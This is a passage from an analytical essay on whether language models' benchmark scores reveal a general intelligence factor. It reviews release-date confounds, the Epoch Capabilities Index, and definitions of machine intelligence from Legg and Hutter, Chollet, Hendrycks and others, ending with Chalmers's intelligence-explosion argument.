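| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |

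The *ADELE technical blog*, from an AI evaluation project, attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little of what a mind can do. This seems right. For example, Burnell and colleagues included four text-prediction tests and found a text-prediction factor. Later batteries left such tests out, so that factor could not appear in them. The positive manifold has been much more consistent across batteries than the number of factors has.

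### What could make models' scores correlate

A correlation between two benchmarks needs a cause that differs from model to model and affects both scores. One obvious candidate is size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Ilić and Gignac found that size accounted for about 25 percent of the variance in the general factor, with the largest gains below 10 billion parameters. Size therefore leaves much of the correlation unexplained. Two tests with loadings of 0.81 on the factor correlate at 0.66, and if size affects them only through the factor, they would still correlate at about 0.59 among models of equal size.

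Training data are another possible explanation. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer suggests that this could produce positive correlations without any shared mechanism. But if all models had absorbed the same data equally, the data would create no differences between their scores and therefore no correlation, as with the thousand identical polymaths. Training data would produce correlations if some developers used more data or cleaned it better, so that their models learned more about every subject. Leaked test questions would have the same effect if the models that had seen more of them on one benchmark had also seen more on the others.

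Developers may also cause the correlations by choosing what to work on. They know the benchmarks and try to build models that do well on them. This has no close equivalent in human testing, because the people who take Wechsler's scale were not designed to score well on it. A company with more money and better engineers can improve its model's mathematics, programming and reading in three separate projects. If richer companies do more of this in every area, the scores will correlate even though the projects are unrelated.

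Epoch AI describes the two extremes as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the contingent world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must invest in each improvement separately. This resembles Thomson's model, with the general factor summarising many separate commercial investments. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic has concentrated on programming with agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

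Researchers can run experiments on AI models that psychologists cannot run on people. They can train two copies of a model, give one extra practice in mathematics, and see whether it also improves at unrelated tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggested something similar, testing altered versions of a model on the same benchmarks. In their own data, models that had gone through instruction tuning (further training in following requests) tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) and to predict ordinary text worse (−0.50). If a single general ability lay behind both skills, both should have improved. This is only weak evidence against such an ability, because instruction tuning is designed to move a model away from predicting text, and the tuned models differed from the others in many ways.

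Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual benchmark that nobody has trained for and checking whether the scores follow the general component. This is like giving children Piaget's tasks. The test is hard to do well because outsiders don't know what a model has seen in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

### Removing the effect of release date

Release date is the most troublesome cause of correlation between benchmarks, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years correlate highly for this reason. Its scores for one measure ran from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way.

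Krakauer tried to remove this effect for five benchmarks, using the 19 models with scores on all of them. The benchmarks were MMLU, two tests of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), one of programming (HumanEval) and one of graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. A model that scored 70 when the line was at 60 for its release date would count as +10.

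Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Suppose it accounted for 60 percent on all five benchmarks and they had nothing else in common. Any two would then correlate at √0.6 × √0.6, or 0.60, and the first component would account for 68 percent of the total variance. So release date alone could produce a larger general factor than psychologists find in people.

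The first component in Krakauer's data was even larger, at 90 percent, and fell to 77 percent after he removed the trend over time. All ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive, with an average of 0.71. Models that scored above the trend for their date on one benchmark usually did so on the others, so steady improvement over time does not fully explain the factor.

Adjusting for release date with a straight line doesn't rule out the other causes of the correlations. Companies often release a large model and a small, cheap one in the same month, and the adjustment doesn't remove the difference between them or differences in budget. A straight line may also miss part of the trend. Krakauer's scores rose faster from about the middle of 2024. When progress speeds up, models from the middle of the period fall below the line on every benchmark and those at the end lie above it,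 so a shared trend still contributes to the correlations. Krakauer partly addresses this by looking at models released close together, where the trend can contribute less. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among seven models released within about a year of one another, and 77 percent among seven released within six months.

### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

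The title of Krakauer's paper, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to a change over time. He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component for each, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond. The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before answering.

| Period | Models | Variance accounted for by the first component |
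|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 percent could plausibly reflect companies first following the same recipe of bigger models and more data, and then specialising, but it is only suggestive because the last period has only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still account for around 60 percent of the variance on average, because the scores of so few models line up to some extent by chance. Krakauer himself says that the data cannot confirm a second factor. In the groups large enough to check, he compared the components with those from shuffled scores, and no second component was larger than chance would produce.

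He puts more weight on the fall from 92 to 77 percent between the two groups of seven models on all five benchmarks, and attributes it to real differences in how companies were building models. Higher scores could explain the fall instead. The average score rose from 59 to 80 percent between those groups, and as good models approach full marks on the easier benchmarks, their scores bunch together and the correlations weaken, much as they did among Guilford's university students. With seven models in each group, chance could also account for much of the difference.

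Krakauer finds another sign of specialisation in the scores after he subtracts the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then become negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that strength in one area makes models weaker in another. The average doesn't support this, because subtracting the first component would tend to produce a similar value anyway. That component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. If five equally variable quantities always add up to zero, their correlations average exactly −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests two narrower groups of skills beneath the general factor but doesn't show that improving one group harms the other.

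### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the best-known attempt to put general capability on a single scale. Simple averages don't work for this, because old and new models rarely take the same benchmarks, and 60 percent on a hard one may be worth more than 90 percent on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, all at once. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

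expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50 percent, one with 150 should score 73 percent, and one with 160 should score 88 percent. If the slope is 0.3, the model with 150 should already score 95 percent, so the benchmark distinguishes sharply between models near 140 and hardly at all between better ones. Models that have no benchmark in common, such as GPT-3 and a current model, can still be connected through models released in between that have taken both old and new benchmarks.

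The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other values follow from the fit. The index requires at least four benchmark scores for each model, and old values can shift slightly when new results are added. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives better estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

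Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had since set a new record of 174.

Epoch AI describes the index's scale as linear, meaning a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. That linearity depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Terman and Merrill had the same difficulty with equal units.

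Perfect scores cause a more practical problem because the curve never quite reaches 100 percent. A perfect score would therefore imply unlimited capability unless the analyst treats it as something slightly lower. Tim H (2026) drew attention to this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On the benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99 percent puts a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9 percent puts it 69 points above. A model's other scores will limit the effect, but the problem grows as the best models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

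### Does the choice of benchmarks change the ranking?

When models differ widely in ability, the choice of benchmarks hardly affects how they rank. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. By the earlier formula, the total scores on two long batteries from different categories would correlate at about 0.68 / 0.79, or 0.86. If each battery mixed the categories, the totals would correlate almost perfectly. These figures are rough and depend heavily on how far apart the models are in ability.

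The choice of benchmarks matters much more among the best models, which are the ones people most want to rank. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index but trails it by three, 164 to 167, on software benchmarks alone. Astra's record mathematics score of 170 helped put it first overall. Epoch AI could have reversed the order by including more software benchmarks and fewer mathematical ones. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have recently improved by 14 points a year, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

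Someone therefore has to decide which benchmarks to include. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, then calculates their weights statistically. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, publishes fixed weights for its rival Intelligence Index. In June it gave 20 percent to GDPval-AA, 16 percent to Terminal-Bench and 6 percent to GPQA. Both methods are reasonable, and they depend on a view about which abilities are worth measuring. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom said that human intelligence scores also depend on such a view if *g* is only an index.

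An index of benchmark scores can be useful without identifying a single ability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index is meant to follow trends over longer periods and avoid dependence on any one benchmark. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. The Time Horizon, a measure by the research organisation METR of how long a task models can complete, also showed a smaller acceleration later that year. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the Time Horizon. The two measures are not independent, however, because Epoch AI includes the Time Horizon among the index's benchmarks. People can use such relationships to forecast what models will be able to do next year without deciding what intelligence is.

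This is a good defence, and Thomson gave the same one for *g*, but it requires the predictions to work on something outside the index. ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but Epoch AI points out that this is expected because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. Predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the calculation would be a better test. *General capability* adds that benchmarks depend partly on the models. People design new benchmarks knowing what current models can do, and developers then work to improve their models' scores on them, so a faster rise in the index might partly reflect more effort on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI acknowledges that such effort can make a model look more capable than it is, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

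The defence also applies only to comparisons between models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the index by placing several levels of human performance on the same scale, which it called "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty value is right for both, which is a failure of measurement invariance. The post therefore tried a version with four separate skills. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test and explains the steep curves by writing that "a little extra intelligence goes a long way", but the calculation would be the same if the quantity were called "benchmark performance" instead of "intelligence".

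## Explicit definitions of intelligence for machines and their own choice of tests

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both had to choose the benchmarks for their indices, because correlations could not determine which ones to include. The natural alternative is to define intelligence first and derive the tests from the definition. Several researchers have tried to do this in a way that covers machines, but each definition leaves some choice of tasks to the tester, so two testers who accept the same definition could still choose different tests. The amount of choice varies greatly between definitions.

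### Every environment that a computer can simulate

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing tests. They objected that the result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on its mix of problems, which reflects its makers' culture, values and theories. Their definition therefore covers every problem that a computer can generate.

They describe a test as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins a dollar for each correct answer. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins turn out to be biased, a good player will notice and change the guess.

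The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all computable environments. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 32 times as much as one with a 15-bit program.

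Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. They favoured simple environments to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as people do in IQ tests. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

The measure sensibly gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. The score can also be defined for a single agent, whereas *g* requires a population.

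Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is hard. But the choice of tasks would be a problem even with unlimited computing power, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in.

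Legg and Hutter call the computer that runs these programs the reference machine. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, which sounds reassuring. But each bit halves a weight, so even five bits can change a weight by a factor of 32. Suppose that there are only two environments and two agents:

| | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
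|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 5 bits | 10 bits | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second environment | 10 bits | 5 bits | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.028 and agent B scores 0.007 on machine 1, and the scores are reversed on machine 2. Choosing a reference machine therefore has the same effect as choosing weights for the tests in a battery, but the weighting is much harder to see.

Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine was simple. Eight years later, Hutter helped to prove that the definition itself offers no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it was designed for. Their proof is surprisingly simple:

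1. Find AIXI's first action. Suppose that it is "left".
2. Invent an environment in which going left brings no reward ever again, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever.
3. Give this environment 99 percent of the weight, and divide the other 1 percent among all the environments in their old proportions.

AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The new weights still satisfy the formal requirements, since every environment has some weight. Each of the old environments keeps at least a hundredth of its former weight, as if its program were less than seven bits longer. Leike and Hutter used a related construction to show that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, can score almost as high as possible. They concluded that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

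That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they built their machines to produce absurd results and called the machines unnatural themselves. Two sensible machines might give quite similar ratings to capable agents, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for deciding which machines are sensible. One could require that a trusted machine be able to simulate the new one with a short program, but somebody would still have to choose the trusted machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by judging all machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution.

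The preference for simple environments is also open to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports measuring success in many environments but rejects giving simple ones more weight. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car. Google's self-driving system would drive better because it starts with knowledge of our world, although it would do worse in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter allow that people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Anyone who counts such a result against the measure already has another idea of intelligence.

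### Learning efficiently, within a stated range of tasks

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that searching for a universal scale of intelligence is a mistake. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. If researchers tested people on running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, they would expect the results to correlate, and could extract a general factor of physical fitness. But a very fit person could not survive in the deep ocean or on Venus. The factor would only describe how people differ in physical tasks that human bodies can do.

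He argues that *g* has the same limitation, because intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can understand and perform. Human thinking is much more specialised than it feels. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point next. They manage two-dimensional puzzles easily, three-dimensional ones with more difficulty and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

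Chollet therefore defines intelligence relative to a scope, meaning a stated range of tasks. Within that scope, it is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks. Priors are what the system already knew about the task, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the solution goes beyond what the system could get from its training and its starting state.

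For example, suppose that two systems reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.5. The second had priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 0.4, so it scores only 0.5. On a benchmark that measured skill alone, they would get the same score. Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill on a known task with enough data or built-in knowledge, without making it any better at the next task.

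The tester has to choose which tasks are in scope and how much value each has. Chollet calls the relative value of different scopes "entirely subjective", and he recommends human tasks because we know of no other scope we could study meaningfully. Two testers can therefore accept the whole formula and still rank the same systems differently, if one cares about mathematics and the other about conversation.

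Chollet tries to make comparisons between people and machines fair by specifying what the test taker may know beforehand. His list comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, and covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. A test built on it should not depend on language or even on learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, so the test would have to change if the theory were revised.

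The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole of such a broad concept. Chollet does not claim that it does. He offers a definition that researchers can use and says that others may be valid in other contexts.

The conditions of a test need defining too. Chollet's article also introduced a benchmark of grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI. Suppose a tester gives one model a benchmark of this kind twice and changes only the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The model scores 60 percent with a plain harness that is the same for every company's models, and 95 percent with a harness that uses the developer's own features for managing the model's context (the material it can draw on at any moment).

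Both scores can be correct because they measure different things. If the developer's features count as part of the system, its score is 95 percent. A tester who wants to compare models under equal conditions should use the 60 percent score.

Chollet's formula suggests that the extra software should count against the system only to the extent that it contains information about how to solve the puzzles. Calculating that amount would require a measure of complexity like the one in Legg and Hutter's definition, which nobody can compute exactly. Neither percentage adjusts for what the model learned in training. So the tester still has to judge which harness makes for a fair comparison.

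### Ten human abilities at ten percent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of thinking of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses psychologists' existing hierarchy of abilities, which grew out of the work of Carroll, Cattell and Horn. Ten broad abilities each count for 10 percent of the score, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

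| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

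Carroll's version of the hierarchy has *g* at the top, but the AGI score does not use *g*. Hendrycks and colleagues do not calculate loadings or correlations between models, and the score adds up how much one system can do.

Equal weights are as much a choice as any others, even though they look neutral. Suppose one critic thinks academic abilities matter most and gives 20 percent each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. Another cares more about memory and speed and gives 20 percent each to working memory, storage, retrieval, and speed. In both cases the other six abilities share the remaining 20 percent equally.

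| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten equal | 27% | 57% |
| Mostly academic abilities | 39% | 79% |
| Mostly memory and speed | 24% | 37% |

Depending on the weights, GPT-5 is either four-fifths of the way to AGI or not much more than a third. The weights also affect how fast the models seem to have improved, since the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 40 points with the first critic's weights and 13 with the second's.

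No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, which did at least as well on every ability. A system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100 percent whatever the weights are, so the weights affect a system's measured distance from AGI but not the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also published the separate scores, so a reader who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the total, as was done here. This is an advantage over a definition in which the weights are hidden in a reference machine.

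Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to adding up the scores at all. A system that could store no new memories would still earn 9 points for doing well on speed, and he doubts that such a system could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, GPT-5 would score zero because of its zero for storage. That seems too harsh for a model with full marks in mathematics. But a tester has to decide how far one ability can make up for another, and psychologists' list of abilities does not specify this.

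The choice of abilities to test affects what a score of 100 percent means. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen, which includes smell, touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. A perfect reasoner with no body could lose up to half its marks on the second scale and none on the first. The scales differ because the researchers disagree about whether intelligence needs a body.

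Using an established list is still better than making one up. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of rival definitions of AGI, credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing the ten areas beforehand, so that a company cannot pass by picking the ones where its model does well. The review distinguishes the theory, which originated independently, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the scores. One could add that the ten areas come from correlations among people's test scores, and a machine's strengths and weaknesses need not follow the same boundaries.

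### Novel goals

Novelty appears in only one of the ten abilities, reasoning about new problems. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) make it central, defining human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perception and thought. Because the definition refers to maximal capacity, a capable person who rarely makes an effort still counts as intelligent. Their definition of artificial intelligence is the same, except that a machine replaces the person and computational algorithms replace perception and thought.

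For actual testing, Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the "maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring". A task is novel if the test taker has never seen it and, preferably, does not know what type of question to expect. It is standardised if everyone takes it under the same conditions, and its scoring is veridical if there are agreed correct answers. To meet the requirement of standard conditions, a tester would at least have to report which harness a model used. Gignac and Szodorai prefer this definition to Legg and Hutter's because an agent could achieve goals in many environments by practising in all of them. They also think Chollet's definition is too narrow, since learning is only one part of human intelligence.

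Requiring novelty rightly excludes some tests, such as a public IQ test whose answers a model has memorised. But novelty comes in degrees. A number series may be new even though its type is thoroughly familiar. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate veridical scoring with a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", which an examinee can answer only if they have met the word before. So in at least some cases, the question must be new but the knowledge needed to answer it must be old. This distinction is usually clear enough for a person, but for a model trained on a large part of the internet, including dictionaries and puzzle books, a tester will have to decide how different a question must be before it counts as novel.

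The tester also has to decide which novel tasks to use. There are endless tasks that neither people nor machines have attempted, and most of them interest no one. Requiring tasks to have agreed answers narrows the choice, but excludes the same kinds of ability that Guttman's rule did. Gignac and Szodorai then return to a general factor to define "general". They describe artificial general intelligence as a reflection of the variance that artificial systems' scores share, so their definition depends on a population of systems as well as a set of tasks.

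### Generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that we stop asking how intelligent a model is. They report that ARC-AGI scores poorly predict which models people prefer and how well models do ordinary work. They also reject what they call realism, the assumption that intelligence is a hidden property that explains performance. If overlap between the tasks can explain why scores correlate, they see no need for another explanation, which is much the same point Thomson made with dice.

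What they keep is generality. Let Q be a probability distribution over tasks, which says how likely each task is to come up, and let f(t) be a model's performance on task *t*, from 0 to 1. The model's generality is its expected score when the task comes from Q:

generality = Σ Q(t) · f(t)

To show that generality does not depend on realism, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first tries to maximise average performance over all three sports and builds a versatile robot. The second assumes that the important tasks are known in advance, takes them to be handball and badminton, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third believes in a hidden "athletic intelligence" and tries to build that. Dhar and colleagues argue that this also fails, because the sports make incompatible demands that no finite description of athletic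 intelligence can capture.

The example is less convincing than it looks. The first engineer succeeds partly because Q included polo from the start, and the second would have done just as well with polo on the list. The objection to the third engineer also proves too much. Dhar and colleagues allow the hidden property to have any number of dimensions, and a list of the robot's three skill levels is a finite description that predicts its performance in all three sports. Such a list would be useless as a theory of athletic intelligence, but that is a different complaint. A single hidden number would be a more serious theory, because it might predict how well a robot would play a sport it had never been tested on.

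The choice of Q can also decide which robot is more general:

| | Handball | Badminton | Polo | Expected score, all sports equally likely | Expected score, polo half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Second robot | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks but don't say who decides what it should represent. They prove that averaging over more independent tasks gives a more precise estimate of the expected score. If a model's performance varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample of 25 tasks gives a standard error of 0.06, and 100 tasks give 0.03. Adding tasks makes the estimate of the average over Q more precise, but it doesn't correct a wrong choice of Q.

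The best reply is that Q can come from use. A hospital can record for a month what its staff ask a model to do and draw test tasks from that record. This requires no theory of intelligence, and the hospital will probably learn more about which model to buy than from any general index. A software company that did the same would get a different Q and might reach the opposite conclusion, since it wants different things from a model. The disagreement is a problem only for someone who wants to say which model is more general without mentioning a user.

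Dhar and colleagues try to make a measure of generality that depends less on the mix of tasks by ordering tasks by difficulty. They plot a model's success rate against difficulty and define a second measure of generality as 1 divided by the spread of that curve. A small spread is supposed to mean that the model succeeds reliably up to some level and then fails. On their formula, however, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond it gets a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11. The weaker model scores about thirty times higher, so the measure cannot be used without also looking at how much a model can do. It also requires a definition of difficulty, which depends on the solver, since multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator.

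### Chalmers's argument without a definition

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also manages without a definition of intelligence, but he needs correlations in its place. He is interested in the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again. He knew that some people deny that intelligence is one thing, or that a human measure of it applies to machines, so he restated the argument in terms of two capacities, G and H. (His G can be any suitable capacity and should not be confused with *g*.) He makes three assumptions:

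1. G is self-amplifying, which means that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G.
2. People can create a system that has more G than they do.
3. G correlates with H, a capacity that we care about, in such a way that a large enough increase in G will always produce a certain small increase in H.

Unless something like a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes, G will grow explosively and H will grow with it. For instance, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If each generation of machines can build a successor with 10 percent more programming ability, that ability will be nearly eleven times as great after 25 generations.

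The third assumption is much stronger than the correlations researchers find among test scores. Suppose that H = 100G / (G + 100), and that existing systems have values of G between 80 and 120. Among those systems, G and H correlate at more than 0.99. But H is only 91 when G is 1,000, and it never reaches 100 however large G becomes. The accuracy of long-range weather forecasts might behave like this, because better programming cannot make the weather less unpredictable. Chalmers's assumption excludes such cases, and a correlation among existing systems is not enough to justify excluding them.

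He also needs increases in G to *produce* increases in H. Programming and medical reasoning may correlate across today's models only because richer companies invest more in both. If so, a model that made itself a better programmer would be no better at medicine, and the correlation, though real, would not support an explosion in medical ability.

Chalmers acknowledged that correlations found among people may not hold among artificial systems, and that each capacity we care about needs its own argument. He found an explosion in scientific ability more plausible than an explosion in happiness. He gave two replies to the worry about machines. First, the correlation need only hold within one type of system, as long as machines of that type keep building more of the same type. Second, G need not correlate with H itself if it correlates with the ability to create systems that have H. For example,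 a brilliant programmer with no medical knowledge might still build an excellent medical system.

The second reply makes the argument considerably more plausible, but it relies on another correlation, between programming ability and the ability to build good medical systems. That correlation could fail if building such a system mostly requires collecting patient records or running clinical trials, which takes time however good the programmer is.
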